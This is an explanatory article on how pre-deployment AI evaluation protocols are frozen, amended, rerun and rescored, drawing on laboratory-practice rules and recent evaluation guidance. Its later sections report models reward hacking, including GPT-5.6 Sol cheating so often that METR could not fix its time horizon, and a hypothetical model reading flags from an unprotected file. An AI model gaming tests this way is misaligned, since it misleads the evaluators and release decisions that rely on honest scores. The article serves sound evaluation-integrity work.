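# How pre-deployment AI evaluations are changed, documented and kept to procedure

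## What is an evaluation procedure, and what counts as changing or breaking it?

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model before release to help decide whether and how to release it. Evaluators look for capabilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon, and for weaknesses in the safeguards against such use. They work from a protocol, a written procedure that sets out what to test, with which settings, in what order, and how to score it. Tests do not always follow the protocol, because software may fail, the developer may swap in a newer version of the model, or time may run out. The usefulness of the result then depends a good deal on how the team handled the change and what it wrote down.

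The developer's own staff test a model first. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes the usual pattern. A developer names in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, then tests whether a new model has any of them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all published frameworks of this kind by April 2025. After a high result, some frameworks attach particular safeguards to the capability, while others call for a second assessment, with safeguards in place, before anyone decides on release. Often a high result first leads to more testing. A model that does consistently worse on biology questions than one already judged safe enough to release may need no further tests, while a stronger model goes on to tests of specific skills and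 perhaps a simulated attack.

Outside evaluators also test models. Some are government bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Others are private organisations such as METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gives such groups early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and, where the question requires it, versions with fewer safeguards. The testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It offers to pay them and says that payment never depends on the result. OpenAI considers their findings when it decides whether to release a model. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before it took its present name in February 2025, the UK institute judged the science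 too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe.

### Ten days and fifty tasks

Suppose a developer gives an outside evaluator ten working days to test how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The evaluator has 50 tasks, and they have agreed that if the model solves 10 or more, it will need stronger safeguards before release. Each task is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must find a string of text hidden on a target computer. The schedule is realistic, since the AI Security Institute allowed one to two weeks for its lightest tier of testing, including quality checks and the report, and another one to two weeks for the tests in its standard tier, which add manual work.

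On the first day the two sides agree which checkpoint to test, with which safeguards switched on, and what question the test should answer. The evaluator then freezes the protocol by giving it a version number, a date and a signature. Recording the plan before the results are known, with a date that others can check, is called preregistration. On the second day the team checks that the target machines start, that every flag is where it should be, and that the model at the other end of the connection is the checkpoint both sides agreed on.

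Days three and four go to tuning. A language model by itself only produces text, so the evaluator adds a harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic that lets the model type commands and read the results. Elicitation means adjusting the prompts, tools and settings to bring out what the model can do. Without it, the team may underestimate the model because of a poor setup. The team has to tune on practice tasks that are separate from the test tasks. The AI Security Institute keeps the two sets apart because tuning on the test tasks can make a model look more capable than it is. The team freezes the protocol before tuning, so the protocol cannot contain the final prompts. On day one, the team can fix how much tuning it will do, on which tasks, and when it will stop. It then runs the test with the harness as it stands when tuning stops.

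The run takes days five to seven. On day eight the team reads the transcripts, the full logs of what the model wrote and what its tools returned. A failed task may mean that the model lacked the skill, that it refused to help, or that a tool crashed. The Frontier Model Forum counts telling refusals from real limits among the practices that make comparisons between models accurate. A success can also fail to show skill, if somebody left the flag in an open folder. Scoring follows on day nine and the report on day ten.

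Any of these steps can change, and the changes fall into four groups. The first is changes to the model. Training has continued in the meantime, and on day six the developer replaces the checkpoint with a newer one. The second is changes to the test materials and the harness, as when an engineer lets each command run for 120 seconds instead of 30. The third is changes to scoring and analysis. After reading the transcripts, the team decides to count a task in which the model found the flag but copied it with a typing error. The fourth is changes to order and timing. An outage delays the team by a day, and they start the run before they have finished checking the environment, or drop the last eight tasks. Dropping those tasks raises the threshold of ten from 20 to 24 per cent of the total and gives the model fewer chances to reach it.

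### Amendments and deviations

Change control is the set of rules by which people propose, assess, approve and record such changes. Laboratories that test chemicals have had a vocabulary for it for decades. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, adopted its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice in 1981. They cover safety studies of pesticides, medicines, food additives and industrial chemicals, and were meant to let one country rely on another's test data without repeating the work. Readers of an AI evaluation are in a similar position, because they did not see the test being run and cannot easily repeat it.

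The OECD's *Council Decision Amending Annex II to the Council Decision* (1998), now in force, defines an amendment as "an intended change to the study plan after the study initiation date" and a deviation as "an unintended departure from the study plan after the study initiation date". The study plan is the protocol, and the initiation date is the day the study director, the one person responsible for the whole study, signs it. Changes made before that signature are just drafting. In the example, the equivalent of the signature is the freeze on day one.

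Amendments and deviations require different records. The study director must justify an amendment, approve it with a dated signature and keep it with the plan. A deviation needs a description, an explanation and a dated acknowledgement, and it goes with the raw data. This makes sense because staff need amendments to know what to do from now on, while later readers need the record of deviations to interpret existing results. For example, if the evaluator decides on Tuesday to allow 120 seconds per command, signs the change and runs the tasks on Wednesday, that is an amendment. If the team finds on day eight that three tasks ran with an outdated prompt, that is a deviation, even if someone signs off on it afterward.

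The OECD's *The Role and Responsibilities of the Study Director in GLP Studies* (1999) allows amendments in response to unexpected events during a study. It goes beyond the definition of an amendment by saying that the director should issue it "before the event occurs", number it, and send it to everyone who received the original plan. The OECD's current list of questions and answers on laboratory practice also calls for an amendment, with reasons, when a laboratory ends a study early.

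### A bug fixed at midnight

Intention and prior approval usually go together. It is easy to build a case where they come apart.

On the night of day five, with 20 of the 50 tasks done, an engineer notices that the harness cuts off the output of long commands, so the model never receives the end of a network scan. She repairs it at midnight and lets the run continue. The evaluation lead reads her message and approves the repair at nine the next morning, after another 15 tasks have run.

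The OECD's definitions depend on intent, so her deliberate repair counts as an amendment. But it did not follow the OECD's rules for issuing amendments, because nobody with the authority to approve it had done so when it took effect. The definitions have no separate term for a deliberate change that takes effect before it is approved.

American regulators rely more on timing to distinguish amendments from deviations. The *Data Quality Webinar Question and Answer Document*, from the veterinary centre of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes an amendment as a change made before staff carry out the task it modifies, and a deviation as a departure from the protocol's procedures, whatever the motive. "Deviation" is just as broad a term in clinical trials. The FDA's draft guidance *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (2024)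 acknowledges that the agency's own regulations do not define it. The agency instead uses an international guideline whose definition, as quoted by RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory staff, covers "any change, divergence, or departure" from the design or procedures in the protocol. A deviation can therefore be deliberate, though Kaushal Shah of Arizona State University, quoted in *Protocol Deviations* (2026) from ACRP, an association of clinical researchers, says such cases are rare and need careful justification.

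The broader sense suits AI testing better. It counts any departure from the protocol in force as a deviation, whether someone notices it at the time or later. An amendment is an intended change that someone approves before it takes effect. Under these definitions, the midnight repair is a deviation for the 15 tasks that ran between midnight and nine, and an amendment from nine o'clock on. The lead's approval may well confirm that the engineer chose wisely, but it does not apply retroactively to those 15 tasks.

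Lanning and Chen (2022), two FDA staff members, describe a very similar training case in *Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) Case Studies*. In a drug study in monkeys, the females on the highest dose fell ill, and at noon on the third day the study director and the veterinarian decided to stop dosing them. The director drafted an amendment, sent it to the sponsor for signature and emailed the technicians, who withheld the afternoon dose. The signatures came on the fourth day. The slides ask whether a deviation occurred and offer four answers, three of them versions of "no" (the amendment covered it, the email covered it, it was a matter of animal welfare). They leave the right answer for discussion, but the next slide cites the laboratory's quality assurance unit for failing to determine whether anyone had departed from the protocol without proper authorisation and documentation, and the closing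 summary lists failure to identify deviations among the common faults. Together these strongly suggest that the answer is yes, though Lanning and Chen speak for themselves and not for the agency. The fault lay in the missing record and not in the decision to stop, since hardly anyone would say that the director should have kept dosing sick animals until the sponsor signed.

For clinical trials, inspection instructions from HHS, the US health department, require prior approval for a deviation that an investigator initiates, unless the change is necessary to remove an apparent immediate hazard to the people in the trial. The engineer faced no such hazard at midnight and could have paused the run, losing nine hours. If she had found that the target machines had an open connection to other people's computers, then by the same reasoning she should have cut the connection first and written it up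 afterwards.

Whether the bug or its repair was the deviation depends on what the protocol said. If it said that the model would see the full output of every command, the first 20 tasks unintentionally departed from the protocol, and the repair brought the test back into line. If it instead specified the exact software version of the harness, the first 20 tasks followed the protocol and the repair was the departure. A careful protocol may include both requirements, which conflict as soon as the bug exists. In any of these cases, the records need to show when the harness changed and which tasks ran on which version.

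### What an unrecorded improvement costs

The engineer's change improved the test, but the FDA's laboratory rules make no exception for improvements. The study director must document, sign and date all changes to an approved protocol, along with the reasons.

Suppose the model solved 1 of the 20 tasks before the midnight repair and 8 of the 30 after it. The report gives nine successes out of 50, one short of the threshold, and the developer releases the model without stronger safeguards. But that score combines results from two different harnesses. At the earlier rate the model would have solved two or three of the 50 tasks, and at the later rate about 13. Part of that gap could be due to luck or easier tasks, but a reader who knew about the repair would at least ask the evaluator to run the first 20 again. Readers who aren't told about it will assume that all 50 tasks were run on the same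 harness, so they have no reason to ask.

The other problem is that the result may have prompted the change. Suppose a repair has no effect on performance, but a team discovers the need for it, and repeats the whole test, only when the first score is ten or more. The team then reports the second score. If the model has a one-in-four chance of solving each task, and the tasks are independent, it scores below ten on a single run about 16 per cent of the time. With the selective rerun, the reported score is below ten about 30 per cent of the time, even though each run is sound on its own. A team that expected the model to be dangerous could bias the result upwards by repairing and rerunning only after low scores. This can happen without dishonesty, because people look harder for bugs when a score surprises them.

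Following a protocol rigidly can also produce misleading results. A harness that hides half the output from the model will give a consistent but wrong answer, and an evaluator trying to find the upper limit of the model's abilities should fix it. The laboratory rules allow amendments for this reason. They would have let the engineer fix the bug but required her to record the time, the reason and the tasks already finished. An AI evaluator would do well to record the score so far too, if anyone had seen it. A reader could then separate the 20 tasks from the 30 and judge whether the running score had influenced the decision.

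## What do evaluators fix in writing before testing starts?

Whether the midnight repair broke the protocol depended on how precisely the protocol described the harness. AI testing has no standard format for protocols. Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026) complain in *PREP-Eval* that even the largest developers' system cards, the reports they publish alongside a new model, contain very little about why the developer chose the tests it reports or whether it ran others and left them out. A company that sells a model has a strong incentive to present it well, and it can do so without falsifying anything if it picks the tests, comparisons or metrics after seeing the scores. A dated plan lets readers see which of those choices the company made before it saw the scores.

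### A plan in six phases

PREP-Eval is a step-by-step procedure for planning and reporting an evaluation of any AI system. It takes its structure from CRISP-DM, a guide to data-mining projects that a large consortium wrote in the late 1990s, and its central method, preregistration, from sciences such as medicine and psychology.

The first phase covers goals. In the ten-day test, the team would write that the result will help the developer decide on safeguards, that the target is one named checkpoint, and that the measure is the share of the 50 tasks that checkpoint solves. The team would also state how precise the answer has to be. A score of 10 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate between about 11 and 33 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). A team that needs more precision has to find more tasks, and it has more time to do so if it learns this on the first day. In the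 same phase, the team lists what could go wrong and a fallback for each case, such as which tasks to drop if the team loses a day to an outage.

In the second phase, the team chooses its methods, justifies them by more than their popularity, and specifies the analysis, including how it will express uncertainty. The third phase produces the project plan and ends with step 3.2, in which the team submits everything so far to a repository that records the date. The registration can be public or private, and the team may leave out sensitive details. A cyber evaluator probably wouldn't publish its tasks, but it could file the plan with a review board or a secure third party.

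Testing starts in the fourth phase, with the set-up, an optional pilot and then the full run. If the pilot exposes a fault, the team changes the protocol and documents the change. In the fifth phase, the team looks over the data before running the planned analysis, and may revise the analysis plan if it records why. In the sixth phase, the team draws its conclusions and, at step 6.4, files a final report next to the registered plan and explains every deviation from that plan.

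The plan can therefore change at several points after registration. Carro and colleagues defend preregistration against two common objections. The first is that it demands too much work up front. They accept that it moves work earlier, but a team that leaves its analysis until later may discover that it has collected too little data, or that none of its tasks measures an important ability. The second is that a registered plan prevents exploration. They reply that registration restricts nothing and only shows which decisions came before the data. They call deviations "completely acceptable, provided the deviations can be explained clearly".

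That standard is lenient. The team in the first section that repaired its harness and reran the test only after high scores could have explained each repair clearly and still reported scores that were too low. An explanation helps a reader most when it comes with the results from before and after the change. PREP-Eval also does not distinguish between amendments and deviations, as the OECD does. A team following PREP-Eval has to record its changes but does not need anyone's signature to make them.

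A team can also fake registration by running the test first and then registering a plan to match. Carro and colleagues think public registration discourages this because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan, and after even a small change the finished test would no longer match it.

Carro and colleagues say their procedure can be counterproductive for purely exploratory work, for routine tests with settled methods, and for evaluations on very short timelines. They consider it most valuable when the results will serve as evidence in an audit or a high-stakes decision. A ten-day test before release fits both descriptions, because it has a very short timeline and feeds a high-stakes decision. Carro and colleagues applied the procedure to five existing studies after the fact and to one hypothetical case, so none of their examples shows whether it helps a team planning against a deadline.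 They also leave open how to turn a result into a decision on deployment, so the threshold of ten successes would have to come from somewhere else.

### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, has drafted voluntary guidance called NIST AI 800-2. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the initial public draft appeared on 30 January 2026 and comments closed on 31 March. NIST appears not to have issued a final text, since its page still presents the document as a draft open for comment and a group of governments that built on it in July 2026 cited the draft version.

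That group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published *Best Practice* (2026). Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The Network wrote the document for outside evaluators who run existing tests that software can score. The document doesn't cover tests of safeguards. It also formally excludes tests of agents, which use tools over many steps. The 50 cyber tasks are agent tests, and the Network says its practices also apply to many tests of this kind.

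The Network wants evaluators to design the protocol first, deciding which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its answers. It takes three principles from the NIST draft: results should be comparable across models, test conditions should resemble real use as far as practical, and the cost should stay reasonable. For comparability, evaluators should score every model's answers in the same way, but they can obtain those answers differently. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, a prompt that works well for one model and badly for another is a poor common standard. In the cyber test, the rule for what counts as a captured flag should be the same for every model, but the harness may differ.

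The protocol also has to settle details that look minor but can decide the outcome, such as how many attempts the model gets at each task and how the team combines them. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving any task on a single attempt. With one attempt each, it will solve about five of the 50 tasks. If the team allows five independent attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the chance per task rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, and the model will solve about 20. A threshold of "ten successes" therefore means little unless the protocol states the number of attempts. The Network asks for the same care with the sampling settings, the amount of reasoning the model may do, the company that hosts the model, and whether safeguards are on or off.

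Some parts of a protocol only take shape through trial and error. For these the Network asks evaluators to document each iteration: what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. They should also keep a record of the settings they tried and discarded. Without it, a reader who sees the final prompt cannot know whether it was the second one the team tried or the two-hundredth. (What else the logs should contain is a matter for a later section.)

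The evaluation code also needs version numbers, so that anyone can trace a result to the version that produced it. The Network suggests a three-number convention common in software, in which the first number goes up after a significant design change, the second after an addition or adjustment, and the third after a bug fix. Under that convention, the midnight repair would take the harness only from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1, even though the model did far better afterwards. Readers can use the version numbers to tell the two batches of results apart, but they need the record of iterations to judge how much a change mattered.

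### Approval before the model arrives

The Network's glossary defines preregistration as documenting, reviewing, revising and approving both the experiments and draft reports of the results before the evaluator starts onboarding the model (connecting it to the test systems). The definition is taken almost word for word from the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 description of its own practice.

The institute drafts its report before testing starts. The draft contains the background and risk model, the tasks, the human or machine baselines, the scoring rules, the planned analysis, and the general form of the claims and headline statements that the team expects to make. Research directors and outside advisers comment on it while there is still time to act on their comments. The institute adopted this practice mainly because of time pressure, as outside evaluators often get access to a model shortly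 before its release.

Most of the plan does not depend on having the model, which partly answers the worry about short timelines. Carro and colleagues may well be right that a team cannot plan carefully inside a ten-day window, but the evaluator in the example could write the scoring rules and the analysis weeks earlier, then fill in the name of the checkpoint and sign on day one.

The institute's practice is weaker than PREP-Eval in one respect. It approves plans internally, and neither the institute nor the Network asks evaluators to deposit the plan where an outsider can check the date, so readers of the report have to trust that the plan was written before testing. The institute's account describes the policy but gives no figures on how often its teams have followed it.

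Approving the plan before evaluators have access to the model, rather than just before the final run, also keeps them from adjusting the plan until the model gives the result they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses this problem in research that uses language models to label data. Ordinary preregistration protects a study because the data do not exist yet, but with a released model, a researcher can try prompts until one gives the desired answer and only then register it. The paper proposes registering the whole procedure and running it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

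They tried this on two questions where they knew there was no effect. One was how many peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were written by AI. The other was whether people ate less on the second of two ordinary days. Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings, they counted every case in which a model produced a false effect, then checked whether the same combination produced one again with the next model released. The false effect did not recur in 17 of 23 cases on the first question and 32 of 44 on the second. In the part of the study they had preregistered, six of seven false effects disappeared.

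Luck probably explains a good part of this. On the second question, Thomas and colleagues counted 53 answers out of 100 as a false effect when the true figure was 50. If each answer were a coin toss, 53 or more would come up about 31 per cent of the time, so roughly 69 per cent of the false effects would vanish at the next model anyway, close to the 73 per cent they observed. Their remedy still works in that case, because a lucky result usually does not repeat on a model that nobody could query beforehand. An outside evaluator who approves the plan before getting access has the same protection. The developer's own staff lack it because they can query each checkpoint throughout training, so a plan they date just before the final run is weaker evidence that they chose it without seeing results.

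### Why tuning needs its own tasks

The UK institute registers only guidelines for tuning and leaves the final prompts, tools and settings undecided. If the team chooses them using the same tasks it later reports results on, those results may partly reflect luck.

Suppose the team writes ten prompts and tries each on the 50 test tasks, and the model has a 20 per cent chance of solving any task with any prompt. The prompts are equally good, but their scores will still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring prompt will score about 20 + 1.54 × 5.7, or 29 per cent. A team that honestly reports that score will report 14 or 15 successes for a model that should get 10.

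Choosing which result to report after testing can change a decision when a model is near a threshold. A model with a true success rate of 12 per cent will reach ten successes about 7 per cent of the time with one fixed prompt. If the team reports the best of ten such prompts, that probability rises to about 52 per cent. A developer that prefers a low score can also bias the result downwards. If it reports the worst of ten equally good set-ups, a true success rate of 20 per cent will appear as about 11 per cent.

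These figures assume that luck has the largest possible effect. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and a model that always solves the same ten tasks and never the other forty will score 20 per cent with every prompt, so choosing the best-scoring prompt cannot raise its score. Most models probably fall between these extremes, so 29 per cent is closer to an upper limit than to a typical figure.

The highest average among ten equally good prompts does not match anything an attacker would experience, even one who tries ten prompts and keeps what works. That attacker gets ten chances at one target, which an evaluator can measure directly by allowing ten attempts per task and reporting the result as such.

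Using separate tasks avoids this problem. The team compares its ten prompts on practice tasks, then runs the highest-scoring one on tasks the team has not used before. That prompt's score falls back to 20 per cent if it was only lucky, but stays higher if the prompt really is better.

The Network calls failing to keep these data apart one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and it recommends a three-way split where possible. The exploratory set has perhaps two to five items, on which people try things by hand and read what the model does. The tuning set, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the items, is for comparing prompts and settings. The evaluation set is the remaining 20 to 30 per cent, which the team uses only for the final reported run and does not look at before then. No item may appear in two sets, and the team should write down how it allocated the items.

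With only 50 tasks, those proportions would leave about 12 for the final run, and one extra success would move the score by about eight points. To keep 50 tasks for the final run, the evaluator would need a pool of roughly 170 to 250. The Network notes that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of tasks in the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. The evaluator in the example has practice tasks outside the 50, which is better if it has the resources to build them.

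The separation also weakens when a team reuses its test tasks. On day eight the team reads the transcripts of all 50 test tasks. If the same people tune the harness for the next model three months later, they already know what the test tasks look like and where the last model got stuck. The final set would count as unseen again only if the team replaced some tasks or had other people do the tuning.

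### A freeze that software enforces

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system that stops engineers from editing files, which a signed protocol does not do. The researchers study AI agents that operate ordinary office software while the information in it changes, for example when a clinic moves an appointment after the agent has looked it up. Before the first run of an experiment, they freeze the tasks, the conditions, the number of actions the agent may take, the stopping rules and the statistical analysis.

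They then compute a hash for each of 29 file locations in their code. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit to the file produces a different string. The list of hashes, called a manifest, also covers the test machines' software images and the name of the model the team requests. The program that launches the tests, called the driver, compares the live files with the manifest and does not run if anything has changed.

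If such a driver had been checking before each task, the midnight repair would have stopped the cyber test. The engineer could still have continued by writing an amendment and building a new manifest, but that would have left a record. Kadu and colleagues say that their system still allows dated amendments and that they disclose them. The software makes changes easy to notice, and the team decides whether anyone has to approve them.

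Their frozen plan also covers rejected, failed and incomplete runs. If the model's provider rejects a run before it begins, the team may replace it, with a limit of two replacements for each combination of model and condition and six in the whole experiment. If the agent runs out of actions, the run counts as a failure. The team also wrote its possible conclusions in advance as templates, and the results determine which one it uses. This is stricter than the UK institute's draft report because the wording for each possible outcome is already written. One experiment reached its cutoff with 21 of 51 planned runs complete, so under the rules the team did not interpret its results.

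Kadu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, approved insurance claims correctly in 1 of 10 cases without a reminder of the current policy, and in 9 of 10 when the policy appeared again before approval. The difference is statistically significant under the registered analysis (p = 0.008), but not under a stricter correction for all 12 tests in the paper (p = 0.078). The team chose the stricter correction after seeing these results. They report both figures and say which analysis came first, so readers can weigh them accordingly.

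The same paper shows that a file can match its hash and still not do what the plan says. For some earlier experiments, the registered plan said that the software should check whether a run was valid before checking whether the agent had succeeded. The code checked for success first, so it never checked successful runs for validity. When the team reviewed 53 successes, it found that nine would have failed at least one archived version of the validity check. Later corrections did not change the verdicts, though the team does not take this as proof that the wrong order was sound. Hashing also has a second limit, because an evaluator cannot hash a model that runs on the developer's computers. The manifest records the name of the model the team requested, which does not guarantee that this model produced the responses.

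### Can anyone plan a search?

Elicitation is the hardest part of a test to write down in advance, because testers decide what to try next after reading each transcript. Fixing the method too early also risks underestimating the model, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the model succeeds six times with a poor harness but would have succeeded fifteen times with a better one, the developer releases it without the safeguards it needs. The AI Security Institute says it is still a long way from being able to claim that its tests elicit close to the most a well-motivated attacker could get from a model.

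The usual reply is that tuning can be open-ended as long as the final run is fixed. Besides the tasks and the tuning time, the evaluator can fix on day one how much computing the team may use, which parts of the harness it may change, and how it will choose the final configuration. The team can try anything within those limits. When tuning stops at the end of day four, the team records the exact prompts, tools and settings in a second freeze, then runs them on the 50 tasks. The UK institute registers only the guidelines and the Network asks for a documented final configuration, so this second freeze combines the two and adds a date.

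For a success rate, the reply seems right. Best-of-ten selection inflates the score when the search and the reported score use the same tasks, and the two freezes keep them separate with some extra paperwork. The freezes do not guarantee a good search, however. The model may refuse half of the test tasks for a reason that never came up on the practice tasks, leaving the team with a properly obtained score that is too low. The team can report that score, keep searching, and label whatever it finds as exploratory. If a model then breaks into a difficult target once, with an unplanned prompt, it has shown that it can, although the team cannot tell from that how often it would.

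The reply applies least to red teaming, in which experts attack a model's safeguards in any way they can think of. There is often no separate final run to plan in advance, because the search for attacks is itself the test. One working attack proves a weakness however the testers found it. If they find none, the result is only as informative as the effort they put in, so the plan should set the number of testers, their hours and the access they will have.

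## How is a test corrected, amended or rerun once it has started?

Testers often discover a fault only after a test has begun. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to document any such fault, assess whether to rerun the affected parts of the test, and record how they responded. It does not explain how to identify the affected parts, which depend mostly on whether the fault is in a single task, the harness, the scoring rule, or the choice of which runs count.

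If a team decides how to handle a fault before anyone has seen a score, the score cannot influence the decision. This is hard in tests of agents, because people often find bugs by reading transcripts, which usually show whether the model succeeded. If a team needs to make a repair after seeing scores, it should apply the repair to every task the fault could have affected, whether the model passed or failed, and report the score from before and after the repair.

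### Broken tasks

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists common ways a task can be broken. The answer key may be wrong, the instructions may be ambiguous, a file may be missing, a service may be unreliable, or the scoring may depend on details that nobody gave the model. These faults usually make a model look weaker than it is. A task can also expose a shortcut, such as a hidden file containing the answer, which makes the model look stronger.

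A few broken tasks can matter a lot when a model scores near a threshold. Suppose the threshold is ten solved tasks out of 50, and a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving any working task. It scores below the threshold about 44 per cent of the time if all 50 tasks work, and about 59 per cent of the time if five of them lack a file that the solution needs.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, had to make much larger repairs to FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. In June 2026 it published an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version of the hardest tier, which had 50 problems at its launch and now has 43. Old scores on that tier do not apply to the new version. Even if the only change were the removal of seven problems, a model that had solved 20 of the 50 could have solved anywhere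 from 13 to 20 of the remaining 43, or 30 to 47 per cent.

How much the evaluator has to rerun depends on the repair. If only the answer key was wrong, the evaluator just has to mark the stored answers again. If the instructions or files changed, every model in the comparison has to attempt the task again. Dropping a task requires no new runs, but the evaluator then has to restate the threshold. Replacing the task avoids restating the threshold, provided the evaluator listed spare tasks at the start and uses the next one on the list.

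Teams tend to look for broken tasks among the ones the model failed. Repairing those tasks can only raise the score, and any tasks the model passed by taking a shortcut go unnoticed. Checking all 50 tasks is safer, as is having someone who does not know which tasks the model solved do the checking.

### Bugs in the harness

When the harness is at fault, the evaluator should rerun every task that ran on the faulty version, including those the model solved. Rerunning only the failures inflates the score by giving the model a second chance at them. Suppose the model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each of 50 tasks, and the repair doesn't change that. It solves about 10 on the first run and about 8 of the remaining 40 on the second, so the evaluator reports about 18 successes when a single run would give about 10.

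Three preprints from 2026 describe mid-test changes in unusual detail. All three are research studies, so no product launch depended on them. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, had AI models write tests for five pieces of Python software. A program then planted small defects in the software and counted how many the tests caught. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the first tests. Then either Claude Sonnet 5 again or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, depending on the condition, saw which defects the tests had missed and wrote more tests to catch them. In the first analysis, the GPT-5.6 Terra condition caught 217 defects that the Claude Sonnet 5 condition missed, and missed none that the Claude Sonnet 5 condition caught (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶).

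A final review of the finished analysis then found that the harness had cut off Claude's replies at 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) but had set no such limit for GPT-5.6 Terra. The harness had rejected the truncated replies, for stated reasons that seemed unrelated to the limit, and given Claude no credit for them. Otterson raised the limit, added a check for truncated replies and reran the affected parts. The difference shrank to five defects against none (p = 0.0625), above the registered threshold of 0.05.

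However, most of that drop came from removing software from the comparison, not from better results for Claude. On one piece of software, Claude caught 32 more defects in the rerun and drew level with its competitor. The other 185 of the original 217 came from software on which the Claude rerun never produced a valid result, so Otterson removed it. The correction shows that the first result was unsound, but nobody knows what a fair comparison on the removed software would have found.

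Otterson attempted this missing part of the experiment five times. The first attempt suffered from the cut-off replies, and all four reruns ended in a deadlock, with programs waiting for one another indefinitely. Before the fifth attempt, Otterson wrote in the log that if it failed, the result would count as missing and there would be no more tries. It failed, and Otterson left the gap in the data. The earlier reruns had produced no scores to choose from; if they had, a stopping rule written so late would be worth little. Repairs raised the study's cost from about $4, for the runs that counted, to about $11 for all the runs.

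Before a follow-up experiment with 20 rounds, Otterson decided that a crashed run would get exactly one rerun before it counted as missing, and that a valid result would be final. These rules applied twice, and in both cases no one could choose between two valid scores. One run crashed and finished on its second try. In another round, a repeat measurement did not match the original, so Otterson discarded the whole round and replaced it.

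Repairing a test after it has started can also make it less independent, because the person making the fix has seen how the model behaves and may unintentionally fit the test harness to it. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured how often AI agents damage a company's records while doing office work, by comparing the database before and after each run. Khurdi tuned the test on four models and held back three others until the final run. Under the registered rules, if the harness needed a fix after one of those three had run, that model would no longer count as unseen, and that part of the study would start again with a new model.

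An evaluator that has to test one particular model before release can still change the tasks. Rerunning the first 20 tasks after the midnight repair in the ten-day test would put all 50 on the same harness, but the engineer would already have read some of the transcripts from the first run. If the team also has spare tasks that nobody has looked at, it can run them on the repaired harness to see whether the model does equally well on them.

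### Changes to the scoring rule

New scoring rules rarely require new runs, because the evaluator can rescore the stored transcripts, but it has to rescore all of them. If the team in the cyber test decides on day eight to accept a flag with a typing error, it needs to check all 50 transcripts for mistyped flags, along with the transcripts of any earlier model it uses for comparison.

The choice of scoring rule can change a result substantially. METR reports a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR's first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, which means scoring well through a shortcut the testers did not intend. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped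 counting those successes.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, cheated so often that METR could not settle on a figure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave it over 100 coding tasks, and normally counts runs with cheating as failures. R&D World gives the estimates under three different rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
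|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

All three estimates come from the same test. The interval in the middle row is very wide because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. Under its standing rule, METR could have published only the 11.3-hour figure. It published all three and considered none of them robust. METR (2026) explains that the result depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating, and that it detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication.

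The same problem could easily decide the result of the cyber test. Suppose the model solves eight tasks properly and gets four more flags by reading them from an unprotected file. Under METR's usual rule, it has eight successes and needs no stronger safeguards. If the shortcuts count, it has 12 and does need them. If the team discards the four tasks, the model has solved 8 of 46, or 17 per cent, which is below the original 20 per cent threshold. It would be better to protect the file and rerun every task on which the model could have read it. That works for an isolated hole, but a model that cheats as often as GPT-5.6 Sol may find another. A real attacker might also look for an unprotected file, so the protocol should specify in advance which shortcuts count.

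A rule that the team fixed in advance can still be ambiguous. Khurdi's registration set a target for how often a single run looks clean on a task where the model sometimes does damage, and required this "pooled" rate to exceed 0.5. The rate is 0.575, which passes, if every combination of model and task counts equally, but 0.494, which fails, if combinations with more damage count for more. Khurdi noticed this after the results were in, kept the first reading as the main one because it fits the rest of the wording better, and reported both. That is probably the best anyone can do at that point. In a release test, the person responsible for the decision should see both readings.

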